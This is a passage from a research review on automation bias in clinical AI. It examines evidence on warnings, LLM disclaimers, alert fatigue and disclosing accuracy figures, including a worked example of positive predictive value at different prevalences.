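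The groups were very small, though. The 92 radiologists were split into seven groups of about 13, and each radiologist received only eight wrong suggestions, so each group made about 104 decisions under wrong advice. If decisions by the same reader are as correlated as assumed earlier (ρ = 0.1), those 104 decisions carry as much information as about 61 independent ones. A comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the video raises accuracy under wrong advice from 28% to about 52%. An improvement of 13 points, the size of the effect in Vicente and Matute's second experiment, would have had about a one-in-three chance of reaching significance. Detecting it reliably would have required about 44 radiologists per group.

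Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume a test on the wrong suggestions alone. The researchers compared diagnostic errors across all 30 suggestions, 22 of which were right, so an improvement confined to the eight wrong ones would have been diluted. The experiment shows that radiologists follow wrong advice and makes it unlikely that a video about AI's pitfalls eliminates the problem, but it can't show whether such a video helps moderately or not at all.

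One exploratory finding offers only weak evidence that scepticism leads radiologists to depart from correct advice. Of the cases in which radiologists saw a correct suggestion and then chose a category that was too low, 96% came from readers who had not watched the purely positive video. But if the groups were about equal in size, about 86% of all readers had not watched it, so the excess is small. Several of these decisions may also have come from the same few people.

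### Telling radiologists that the AI's result will be kept

A hospital can also change how clinicians respond to AI without telling them anything about its accuracy. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked six radiologists at one site to read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. Half the X-rays showed lung cancer. The radiologists decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan, which gives a more detailed image.

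They worked without AI in the first session. In the other three, a sham AI labelled each X-ray normal or abnormal. It missed the cancer in four cases and raised a false alarm in eight. In one session the experimenter told the radiologists that the AI's results would be deleted, and in another that they would be saved in the patient's file. The last session also used saved results, but added a box around the suspicious area whenever the AI labelled an X-ray abnormal. The researchers excluded one radiologist, who had guessed that the experiment might be about the radiologists' own behaviour and had not noticed whether results were saved or deleted.

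| Session | Cancers missed when the AI missed them | False alarms when the AI raised them |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI results deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI results kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI results kept, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists raised significantly fewer false alarms when they believed that the AI's results would be deleted. They also missed fewer cancers, but that difference was not significant. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that keeping a record of the AI's opinion makes it legally riskier to disagree, because the record leaves evidence when a radiologist wrongly overrules the AI.

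Five radiologists made only 20 decisions on the cancers that the AI missed and 40 on its false alarms, so the differences between kept and deleted results amount to about one and two decisions respectively. The radiologists also knew that no real patient or lawsuit was involved, which could have weakened the effect. A larger and more secure finding is that, even with deleted results, the radiologists missed far more of these cancers than the 2.7% that they missed without the AI.

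Unlike the videos, this message was about the consequences of disagreeing with the AI, which may influence radiologists even when they already know that it makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. If Bernstein and colleagues are right about the legal risk, a hospital that warns clinicians about AI errors may undermine that warning by storing every disagreement with the AI in the patient's file.

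### A 2026 trial with physicians

A more recent trial on clinicians combined a reminder that the AI can be wrong with a signal about each case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and put serious errors into the advice for three of them. They randomly assigned the physicians to see either the advice alone or the advice with ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the quality of the diagnostic reasoning.

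The group with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is one of the better results for any safeguard tested on doctors, but we can't attribute it to a general warning. According to the trial's registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, three LLMs each rated their confidence in the advice, and the average set the colour. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange that it was above this but below 100%, and green that all three were fully confident. Red therefore gave physicians a reason to doubt that particular answer, which a general warning doesn't do.

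The trial did not test the parts separately, so the traffic light could account for the whole benefit. The 7.6 points are a difference in average scores, so we can't tell from them whether the physicians rejected more of the wrong advice or made better use of the right advice. All of the physicians had completed at least ten hours of training on LLMs, and those without such training might respond differently.

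### Why lay people and professionals seem to respond differently

Warnings appear to help lay people but not radiologists, though sample size alone could account for much of this difference. The radiologists' result is compatible with an effect as large as any that Vicente and Matute found, and the lay results are themselves inconsistent. Vicente and Matute describe an earlier experiment by Vered and colleagues in which participants learned that the AI's advice was not always correct and that they could change or contradict it, but still followed its wrong recommendations.

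Wording is a less convincing explanation. The Warwick experiments suggest that a forceful message works better than a mild one, though no single experiment compared the two. But in Vicente and Matute's experiments, the same polite two-sentence message had a clear effect in one experiment and hardly any in the next. The content of a message may matter more than its force. The forceful Warwick message described the user's own tendency to rely on the marks and search poorly, whereas most warnings mention only the AI's mistakes. No experiment described here tests the effect of that difference alone.

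Task difficulty probably matters, because a warning can only prompt people to look again. Anyone who looked again at the tissue samples and compared the amounts of dark and light could see that the label was wrong. On a mammogram, a suggestion of category 3 instead of 4 may still look reasonable after a second look. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* similarly suggests that clinicians accept recommendations they trust less because some are plausible or hard to verify independently.

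But people also follow advice whose errors are easy to see. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, warned participants got 32% of the 60/40 samples wrong, while people without AI got only 4% wrong. The radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment nearly always spotted the four cancers when working alone, but missed up to a third of them when the AI called the X-ray normal. A warning probably helps only when people can see the error by checking, and even then the warning can fail.

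The harm a warning can do is also harder to see when the task is easy. People who can classify a sample by themselves lose little if they distrust correct advice, because they will reach the same answer anyway. A radiologist who is unsure about a mammogram and distrusts correct advice is more likely to end up with the wrong answer. The lay experiments found little sign that warnings cause blanket scepticism, but because the task was easy, they are a poor guide to whether this would happen in a clinic.

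The Warwick participants also put less effort into each mammogram, spending less than two seconds on it in the second experiment, while the radiologists in Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' study spent 1.3 minutes on average. But the warned participants at Warwick were no slower than the others (1.6 seconds against 1.7), so longer inspection can't explain why they made fewer errors.

Professionals may also be less prone to over-reliance to begin with. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 scoping review, found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow incorrect advice. A warning would then have less over-reliance to correct, but the radiologists were right only 28% of the time when the advice was wrong, so they appear to have had ample room for improvement. Most had never used CAD or AI at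 work, so most can't have grown tired of hearing about its faults through using it there.

The same review found that people with negative attitudes towards AI agreed with its recommendations less often, but none of the 11 studies that measured these attitudes beforehand examined whether they affected performance. A video that makes clinicians think worse of AI could therefore make them sceptical of all its advice, including advice that is correct.

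A warning isn't sufficient even for people with medical training. Lyell and colleagues warned medical students that the alerts could be wrong, but the students still missed most of the dangerous prescriptions when they were. Since every student received the warning, the experiment can't show whether it helped.

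## Disclaimers attached to every AI answer

Many AI products show the same disclaimer with every answer, such as ChatGPT's "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Clinicians don't have to remember it, as they would a warning given once before use, because it is on the screen whenever they make a decision. But it also appears the hundreds of times the AI is right, so people may stop reading it.

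Some companies show the same disclaimer under every conversation. Other disclaimers appear in the answer, where an LLM writes that it is not a doctor or can't replace one. Researchers have mostly counted the second type, which varies a great deal between models.

### How often LLMs include a disclaimer

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested 17 LLMs released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 common patient questions. An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if it explicitly said that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. A suggestion to see a doctor did not count. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models.

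The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so part of the decline could reflect which companies' models entered the sample later. But the rate also fell among OpenAI's models, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5. Even in 2022, disclaimers were concentrated in a few subjects. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers on mental health and 0.3% of its answers on drug safety and interactions.

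Sharma and colleagues also asked about mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, and report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% of answers in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash included a disclaimer in 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image, and the other three 2025 models almost never included one, so the simple average for the four is about 10%.

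Studies that define disclaimers more broadly find far more of them. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, collected 908 answers from four LLMs in July 2025 and counted advice to see a doctor as well as statements about the model's limits. Advice to consult a professional appeared in 97% of the answers. Grok 3 had produced no disclaimers in response to Sharma and colleagues' questions, but 89% of its answers in this study included explicit advice to seek medical help. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, also used a broad definition when they tested ten LLMs on back pain in November 2025. They found disclaimers in 83% of answers to written questions but in only 14 of 50 answers about medical images.

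Differences in definition don't explain all of the variation. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of hip X-rays in cerebral palsy, defined disclaimers much as Sharma and colleagues did and found them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers. Sharma and colleagues found them in at most 12% of the same model's answers about mammograms. The wording of the question probably matters, and how researchers access the model may matter too. Sharma and colleagues used a programming interface, which bypasses the chat window and any warning the company displays there.

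*Curbside Chatbots* (November 2026), the most recent count, analysed 35,055 answers from 41 LLMs to clinicians' and patients' questions about mental health treatment. Overall, 11% of the answers included a statement that the model was not qualified to give medical advice, and 85% included a recommendation to consult a professional. For clinicians' questions, these figures fell to 6% and 66%.

The 11% is higher than the 0.97% that Sharma and colleagues found for 2025 models, but this doesn't show that disclaimers are becoming common again, because the questions differed and a few models account for much of the total. Qwen 3.5 Plus included a disclaimer in 91% of its answers and produced about a fifth of all the disclaimers counted, while 21 of the 41 models included one in fewer than 2% of theirs. So a hospital can't assume that a particular LLM will add a disclaimer to its answers. The usual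 wording is also of little use to clinicians, who already know that the software is not a doctor and are the professionals that users are advised to consult.

### Experiments on disclaimers

No trial appears to have tested a fixed disclaimer on qualified clinicians. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues instead saw a rating that changed from case to case.

The closest evidence comes from medical students. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, in favor of the other. The half who saw ChatGPT's standard disclaimer displayed prominently with the explanation changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who saw no disclaimer.

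Students in both groups changed their minds so rarely that the disclaimer had little room to make them more cautious. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is also wide (0.46 to 2.59), so the disclaimer could have cut the rate of changes to about 8% or raised it to about 32%. And because every case fit both diagnoses by design, the advice was never clearly right or wrong, so the trial didn't test whether the disclaimer would help students reject mistakes.

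*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured responses to good and bad advice separately, but its 400 participants were paid online workers in the United States, not clinicians. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group's advice always ended with a reminder to verify the information, because the LLM might "not have complete information about your context". Other groups saw unmodified advice or advice altered in other ways.

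The table shows how often people followed advice they initially disagreed with. For the jars, following the advice means moving more than halfway towards the LLM's number. The values of d′ (how well people distinguish good advice from bad) and c (how reluctant they are to accept any advice) are calculated from the published rates.

| Task | Disclaimer | Followed helpful advice | Followed unhelpful advice | d′ | c |
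|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | No | 66% | 56% | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Logic questions | Yes | 71% | 44% | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Estimating jars | No | 80% | 61% | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Estimating jars | Yes | 74% | 53% | 0.6 | −0.4 |

On the logic questions, people who saw the disclaimer followed less of the bad advice and no less of the good advice, which is selective scepticism. On the jars, they followed less of both, and their d′ did not change. This looks like blanket scepticism, although none of the differences on the jars in the table was statistically significant. If those differences are real, the disclaimer would do more harm than good there when the AI is right most of the time.

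The encouraging result on the logic questions is weak evidence that the disclaimer helps. Bo and colleagues divided the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice, and the disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). This was the only significant improvement among 12 such comparisons across the three interventions, and chance alone might produce about one. There were also only two logic questions, so the disclaimer might work differently on others.

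The disclaimer also did not significantly improve people's final accuracy on either task. Participants had answered only 36% of the logic questions correctly on their own, and the researchers counted any refusal to switch to a wrong answer as a success, even if the person's own answer was also wrong. By this measure, a clinician who rejects the AI's wrong diagnosis but keeps their own wrong one has avoided over-reliance, though the patient is no better off.

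Disclaimers may not change what people think of the answer, either. *Always Check Important Information!* (Henestrosa and Kimmerle, 2025) reported three experiments on AI-written science texts and found no effect of the type of disclaimer on how people judged the text. A basic disclaimer made no difference compared with none. In one experiment, however, a longer message about AI's limitations led to higher credibility ratings, as did a message about its strengths. Readers may take an admission of limits as a sign of honesty, in which case a more detailed disclaimer could have the opposite of its intended effect. The experiments measured only opinions of the text and its author, not whether anyone relied on the text.

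Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people whether they would seek a second opinion after reading chatbot advice about common symptoms. About 88% said they would after wrong advice on heartburn with a disclaimer, and about as many said so after wrong advice on a rash without one. The comparison is weak because the scenarios also differed in symptoms and tone, and everyone saw them in the same order. Still, it suggests that people react to the content of the advice as well as to the caution attached to it.

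### The same message on right and wrong answers

A disclaimer that appears with every answer gives no information about the particular case. If an LLM is wrong in 5% of cases, then 5% of the answers with a disclaimer are wrong, so seeing the disclaimer should not change how likely the clinician thinks an error is. It can remind clinicians to check answers in general, but it gives them no reason to check one answer more carefully than another.

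Disclaimers written by the LLM itself appear on only some answers, so they could be more informative than a fixed disclaimer, but only if they appear more often when the answer is wrong. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested this with ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, how often a case drew a disclaimer had almost no correlation with how often it drew a potentially harmful answer.

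LLMs seem to adjust their cautions to how serious the case is. Reis and colleagues found that all four of their models gave more urgent advice to see a doctor when the symptoms were more urgent. In Sharma and colleagues' study, disclaimers were more common for images that showed pneumonia or suspected cancer than for those with normal or harmless findings. This adjustment may help a patient decide whether to go to hospital, but a clinician would learn little from it about whether to believe the diagnosis, because a serious case is not necessarily one the AI got wrong.

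People also tend to respond less and less to an unchanging message that keeps recurring without consequence, which is called habituation. Hospitals call the problem alert fatigue when clinicians receive so many computer alerts that they begin to dismiss them unread. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a review of research on prescribing software, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Not all of these overrides were mistakes, since many alerts concern risks that the doctor already knows about and has good reason to accept.

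*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (2017), by Jessica Ancker and colleagues, provides better evidence that repetition matters. The study used the records of 112 primary care clinicians. They were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder they received in a patient's visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats. The study was observational, so visits with many reminders may have differed in other ways, but the second result is what we would expect from habituation.

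Fixed disclaimers probably work less well than these alerts. A drug alert interrupts the doctor and concerns a particular prescription, so a doctor who ignores it may miss a real danger. A disclaimer usually sits below the text, requires no response and is never about a particular patient. A clinician who asks an LLM 20 questions a day would see it 100 times in a working week and would miss nothing by skipping it.

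The experiments on disclaimers were too short to measure whether the effect lasts. Participants saw advice on only four questions in Bo and colleagues' experiment and three in Kıyak and colleagues' trial, so the disclaimer was still fairly new to them. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may not last, and suggest that disclaimers work best for new or occasional users. They mention, as one remedy, showing the message only when error rates are particularly high, which would make it rarer and more informative. But this would require a way to identify when the system is likely to be wrong.

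Users already seem tired of the standard wording. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), a survey of mostly regular AI users, phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" consistently received low ratings. Respondents preferred instructions such as "double-check for accuracy". Such instructions may well be better than reminders of what people already know, but the survey measured which messages people liked, not whether they then checked anything.

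### The case for keeping disclaimers

Disclaimers are easy to add and take little time to read. Participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment spent about as long on advice with a disclaimer as on advice without one, while the other two interventions slowed them down. Even a small reduction in over-reliance would therefore make disclaimers worthwhile, provided that people did not also reject more good advice.

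A disclaimer also reaches people whom training misses, such as a locum on a first shift or a doctor who opens a public chatbot on a phone, and it may be the only caution some of them receive. There is some evidence that disclaimers can change what members of the public do. In an experiment with voice assistants cited by Reis and colleagues (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021, *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*), people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. But some participants thought the disclaimer stated the obvious, and one dismissed it as the company protecting itself.

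Disclaimers also let companies put on record what a product is for. If a chatbot's maker states that it is not meant for diagnosis, a clinician who uses it to diagnose has at least been warned. The legal protection may be limited, however. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading answer even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Courts in several countries have also penalised lawyers who filed documents with citations invented by AI, treating the errors as the lawyers' failure to check. If courts take the same view of medicine, a disclaimer will not excuse a clinician who accepts a wrong diagnosis without checking it.

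## Telling clinicians how accurate the AI is

Unlike a general warning, a disclosed accuracy figure could in principle correct clinicians who underrate the AI as well as those who overrate it. But every product has several accuracy figures, and some vary widely between patient groups. In one experiment, students who knew the AI's error rate followed less of its wrong advice. In another, radiologists saw how an AI had performed in tests before they used it, but its predictions did not make them more accurate on average.

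### What each figure means

Suppose that an AI either flags a patient as having a disease or gives an all-clear. A vendor could describe its performance with any of these figures:

- **Overall accuracy** is the share of all patients whom the AI classifies correctly.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of patients with the disease whom the AI flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of patients without the disease whom the AI clears.
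- **Positive predictive value (PPV)** is the share of flags that are right.
- **False discovery rate** is the share of flags that are wrong, or 100% minus the PPV.
- **False omission rate** is the share of all-clears that are wrong.

Sensitivity and specificity apply to patients whose true condition we already know. A clinician who sees a flag or an all-clear doesn't yet know whether the patient is ill. The clinician can use the PPV and the false discovery rate to judge how far to trust a flag, and the false omission rate to judge how far to trust an all-clear. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, these three figures depend directly on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease.

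Among 10,000 patients, 1% of whom have the disease, an AI with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 90 of the 100 patients with the disease and wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 without it. Only 90 of its 1,080 flags (8.3%) are right. If half of the patients had the disease, as is common in reader studies, 90% of the flags would be right.

| Per 10,000 patients | 1% have the disease | 50% have the disease |
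|---|---|---|
| Right flags | 90 | 4,500 |
| Wrong flags | 990 | 500 |
| Right all-clears | 8,910 | 4,500 |
| Wrong all-clears | 10 | 500 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 8.3% | 90% |
| False discovery rate | 91.7% | 10% |
| False omission rate | 0.1% | 10% |

The calculation is simpler with odds. A flag multiplies the odds of disease by a fixed amount:

odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

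Here the multiplier is 0.9/0.1 = 9. At 1% prevalence, the odds rise from 1:99 to 9:99, which is a PPV of 8.3%. At 50% prevalence, they rise from 1:1 to 9:1, which is a PPV of 90%. A hospital that knows its prevalence can use this formula to convert a vendor's sensitivity and specificity into a PPV for its own patients.

Overall accuracy is 90% in both columns, so a clinician who knows only that figure can't tell that flags are far less reliable in one setting than in the other. Overall accuracy can also make a useless product look good. At 1% prevalence, software that cleared every patient would be 99% accurate but would never find the disease.

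The false discovery rate can mislead in the other direction. A clinician who hears that 92% of flags are wrong may start to ignore them. But at 1% prevalence, flagged patients are still about eight times as likely as the average patient to have the disease, and they include 90 of every 100 patients who have it. A low PPV may be acceptable in screening, where a flag usually leads to another test rather than straight to treatment.

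These figures also change with the threshold at which the software flags a case, so a single disclosed figure applies to only one threshold. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026) therefore plots the false discovery and false omission rates of mammography AI as curves.

### The same product in a study and in a clinic

Prevalence has just as large an effect with real software. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, 379 of 758 mammography examinations were from women with cancer. On its own, the AI flagged 261 of these and 15 of the others, so 95% of its flags were correct. Of the 482 examinations it did not flag, 118 (24%) were from women with cancer.

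In ordinary screening, about six women in 1,000 have a detectable cancer. If the AI's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, only about 10% of its flags would be right and 0.2% of its all-clears would be wrong. A radiologist who relied on the figures from the study would trust the flags far too much and the all-clears far too little. (Sensitivity and specificity can shift too, for instance if the cancers in a study are easier or harder to see than usual.)

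Comparisons between an AI and radiologists are also unreliable when cancers are unusually common. The software and the radiologists who had originally screened the women in the study both had a specificity of 96%. The study's own radiologists had a specificity of only 67% without AI, which makes the software look much better at recognising healthy breasts. They flagged 59% of the examinations, while the original radiologists flagged 34%. They probably flagged more because half of the women had cancer, though they may also have been less worried about false alarms because no patient would be recalled.

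### "20% wrong" or "80% correct"

People may respond differently to two figures that mean the same thing. Vicente and Matute cite research in which physicians were more likely to choose surgery when they saw survival rates than when they saw the equivalent death rates. Their first experiment tested whether such framing also matters for AI advice. They randomly assigned 175 university students (average age 18.5) to read one of three descriptions of a sham AI. One group read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and the third saw no figure. The students then did the cell-sample task described earlier, first with the AI and then without it.

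The AI was wrong on ten of the 60 samples it labelled, or 17%, which the researchers rounded to 20%. All ten had 40% dark cells and 60% light cells. The table shows how often students misclassified samples of this kind.

| Description of the AI | Students | Errors with the AI on | Errors after the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% wrong | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| 80% correct | 52 | 20% | 13% |
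| No figure | 59 | 29% | 19% |

The results are in the order that the researchers predicted, but only one difference between groups was statistically significant. The researchers split the ten samples into two blocks of five, and in the second block, students who had read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than students who had seen no figure (p = 0.022). Students who had read "80% correct" did not differ significantly in that block from those who had seen no figure (p = 0.26) or those who had read "20% wrong" (p = 0.997). The three groups also did not differ significantly in a separate analysis of all ten samples (p = 0.068).

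The gap opened in the second block because the uninformed students began to follow more of the wrong advice, while the other two groups stayed about as cautious as before. Disclosing the AI's accuracy may therefore keep people from growing complacent as they get used to an AI that is usually right. The students worked with the AI for only 60 samples, so it is unclear whether the effect would last over months of use.

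The experiment also doesn't show which framing is better. The published averages and standard deviations give a difference of 7 percentage points between "20% wrong" and "80% correct", with a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to 19. With groups of this size, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference was about 16 points or more. The paper's abstract nevertheless concludes that emphasising the risk of error worked better than emphasising accuracy.

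There is better evidence that seeing either figure helps. Students in the two informed groups combined made about 13 points fewer errors than those who saw no figure (95% confidence interval about 2 to 24), but the researchers had not planned this comparison. The general warning in their second experiment also reduced errors by about 13 points, but by only 3 points in the replication. The experiments provide no evidence that a figure works better than a warning without one.

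After the researchers switched the AI off, the groups no longer differed significantly. They also did not differ significantly on ambiguous samples, which had equal numbers of dark and light cells. Students classified these in line with the AI's earlier errors 45% of the time after reading "20% wrong", 46% after "80% correct" and 54% after seeing no figure. All three groups made few errors on samples where the AI had been right, so the figures did not seem to cause harmful scepticism. But as with the general warnings, students who distrusted correct advice could easily find the answer themselves.

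Both messages gave only the overall error rate, but separate rates for each label would have been more useful. For about half of the students, the AI's errors were all false positives. It labelled 40 samples as diseased, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 as healthy, all correctly, so its false discovery rate was 25% and its false omission rate was zero. These students needed to check only the "diseased" labels, but "20% wrong" didn't distinguish between the two labels. For the other students, the pattern was reversed. No group saw separate error rates, so we don't know whether students would have used them.

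### Earlier experiments on framing

Other experiments that used the same two framings had conflicting results on whether the wording matters. Vicente and Matute report one by Lacson and colleagues, in which people looked for a target letter among other letters with the help of an automated aid. People used the aid differently depending on whether the researchers described it as 80% correct or 20% incorrect.

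*The effect of message framing and timing* (Kim and Song, 2020) used a desert survival exercise to compare positive framing, negative framing and no information about an AI's performance. People accepted the AI's suggestions more, and thought them more reasonable, when they saw no performance information. Results did not differ between the two framings. Vicente and Matute suggest that any performance information may make people more critical. But people could have rejected more right advice as well as more wrong advice, so these results can't show whether disclosure led to better decisions.

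All of these experiments described the system as about 80% accurate, which may disappoint people who expect computers to be nearly perfect. A figure of 97% might not make them more cautious, and might even lead them to check less. The results therefore do not show that disclosing accuracy generally makes people more cautious, and they may not apply to a hospital whose AI is much more accurate than 80%.

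In 2019, Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach published experiments in which laypeople used a model's predictions after learning its stated accuracy. Their trust depended on both the stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed, and what they observed could change the effect of the stated figure. A clinician who uses the same product every day might therefore rely more on experience than on a number from the manual, but experience is a poor guide if the clinician rarely finds out which suggestions were wrong.

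### Radiologists who had seen the AI's results

Clinicians have to combine an accurate AI's predictions with their own judgement to make good use of it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists read some X-rays with AI predictions and some without, and estimated the probability that each of several abnormalities was present. The researchers compared these estimates with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the abnormalities have no definitive test.

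The experiment used CheXpert, a research AI model from 2019, so its results are more informative about radiologists than about current software. CheXpert estimated the probability of each abnormality from the X-ray alone.

Before they started, the radiologists saw charts of the AI's accuracy for different abnormalities, a summary of how it compared with radiologists in earlier research, and 50 example X-rays with its predictions. The charts included the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the AI gives a randomly chosen patient with an abnormality a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Neither AUC nor overall accuracy measures how often the AI is right when it flags an abnormality.

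The AI had a higher AUC than 78% of the radiologists. Access to its predictions moved the radiologists' probability estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when the AI was uncertain. Financial rewards for accuracy made no significant difference.

This was a missed opportunity, because the radiologists had information that the AI lacked. They could see the patient's clinical history in some of the readings, and their own assessments contained useful information beyond the AI's prediction. The researchers estimate that ideal use of both sources would have achieved an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone.

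### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combined the two sources of evidence perfectly. In simplified form, their model is:

log(final odds) = w₁ × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + w₂ × log(radiologist's own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the patient had the abnormality than if the patient didn't. Two weights measure how much radiologists use the AI's evidence and their own judgement. An ideal radiologist would have a weight of 1 for both. The estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for the radiologists' own judgement.

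Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance that an abnormality is present, and the AI's prediction is nine times as likely if the abnormality is present as if it is absent. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the probability should rise to 69%. With the estimated weights, it rises to only 34%.

But the AI's prediction and the radiologist's own reading are not independent evidence, because both are based on the same X-ray. If both rely on the same shadow, the AI's prediction adds less information than it seems to. In the model that fitted best, radiologists treated the two as independent.

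Ignoring the overlap can lead radiologists to revise their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose an abnormality is uncommon and the AI gives it a probability of 30%. For an average patient, that is a reason for concern. But if the radiologist has already seen a suspicious shadow, and the AI usually gives such shadows a much higher score, 30% should make the radiologist less concerned. In the experiment, radiologists on average raised their estimates when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, whereas an ideal reader would have lowered them.

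How much the radiologists neglected the AI depends on how the researchers measured the radiologists' own judgement. When the researchers adjusted the radiologists' stated probabilities to match how often abnormalities were present, the weights became 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologists' own judgement. By this measure, the radiologists weighted the two almost equally, but gave too little weight to each. After the adjustment, there was still evidence that they ignored the overlap between the two.

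Everyone in the experiment saw the AI's accuracy results in advance, so we can't tell whether disclosure raised or lowered their use of its predictions. Disclosure clearly wasn't enough to make them use the predictions well. A low opinion of the AI doesn't seem to explain this, since only 16% of the radiologists surveyed afterwards thought it was inaccurate and 13% thought it was unlikely to be helpful in practice.

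Radiologists might give the AI more weight if they saw a better accuracy figure, but they still wouldn't know how much of the AI's evidence they had already counted. The extra weight would help when the AI's prediction moved them toward the right answer and do more damage when it moved them away from it.

### When disclosure should increase reliance

Disclosing an AI's true accuracy should make some clinicians rely on it more, although hospitals usually think of disclosure as a protection against over-reliance. The dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues knew that the AI was 80% accurate, and they would have been right in 79% of their decisions if they had copied it every time. But they rarely changed a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and their accuracy rose only from 64% to 65%.

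One possible reason is that clinicians have to compare the AI's accuracy with their own, which they may misjudge. A dermatologist who hears that the AI is 80% accurate and believes that their own accuracy is 90% has good reason to ignore the AI when they disagree. If their accuracy is really 64%, repeating the AI's figure won't correct their overestimate of themselves. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 replication study by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with more realistic beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from AI. A hospital could therefore try showing clinicians their own results on the same kinds of case beside the AI's, though Martin's finding is a correlation and doesn't show that this would work.

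Some clinicians may also be more suspicious of a machine than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), a second radiologist reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or a human. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. But the second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%), because it raised more false alarms than the human readers did. Telling readers like these, who already overturn the AI's mistakes fairly often, that it has a high false discovery rate might lead them to dismiss more of its correct flags.

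The same clinicians can rely on AI too much in some cases and too little in others. The physicians in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues made both mistakes, each in about a third of the cases where it was possible. An accuracy figure that made them trust the AI more in every case would lead them to accept more of its correct advice but also more of its wrong advice, and a figure that made them more sceptical would do the reverse.

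### What trials on clinicians can tell us

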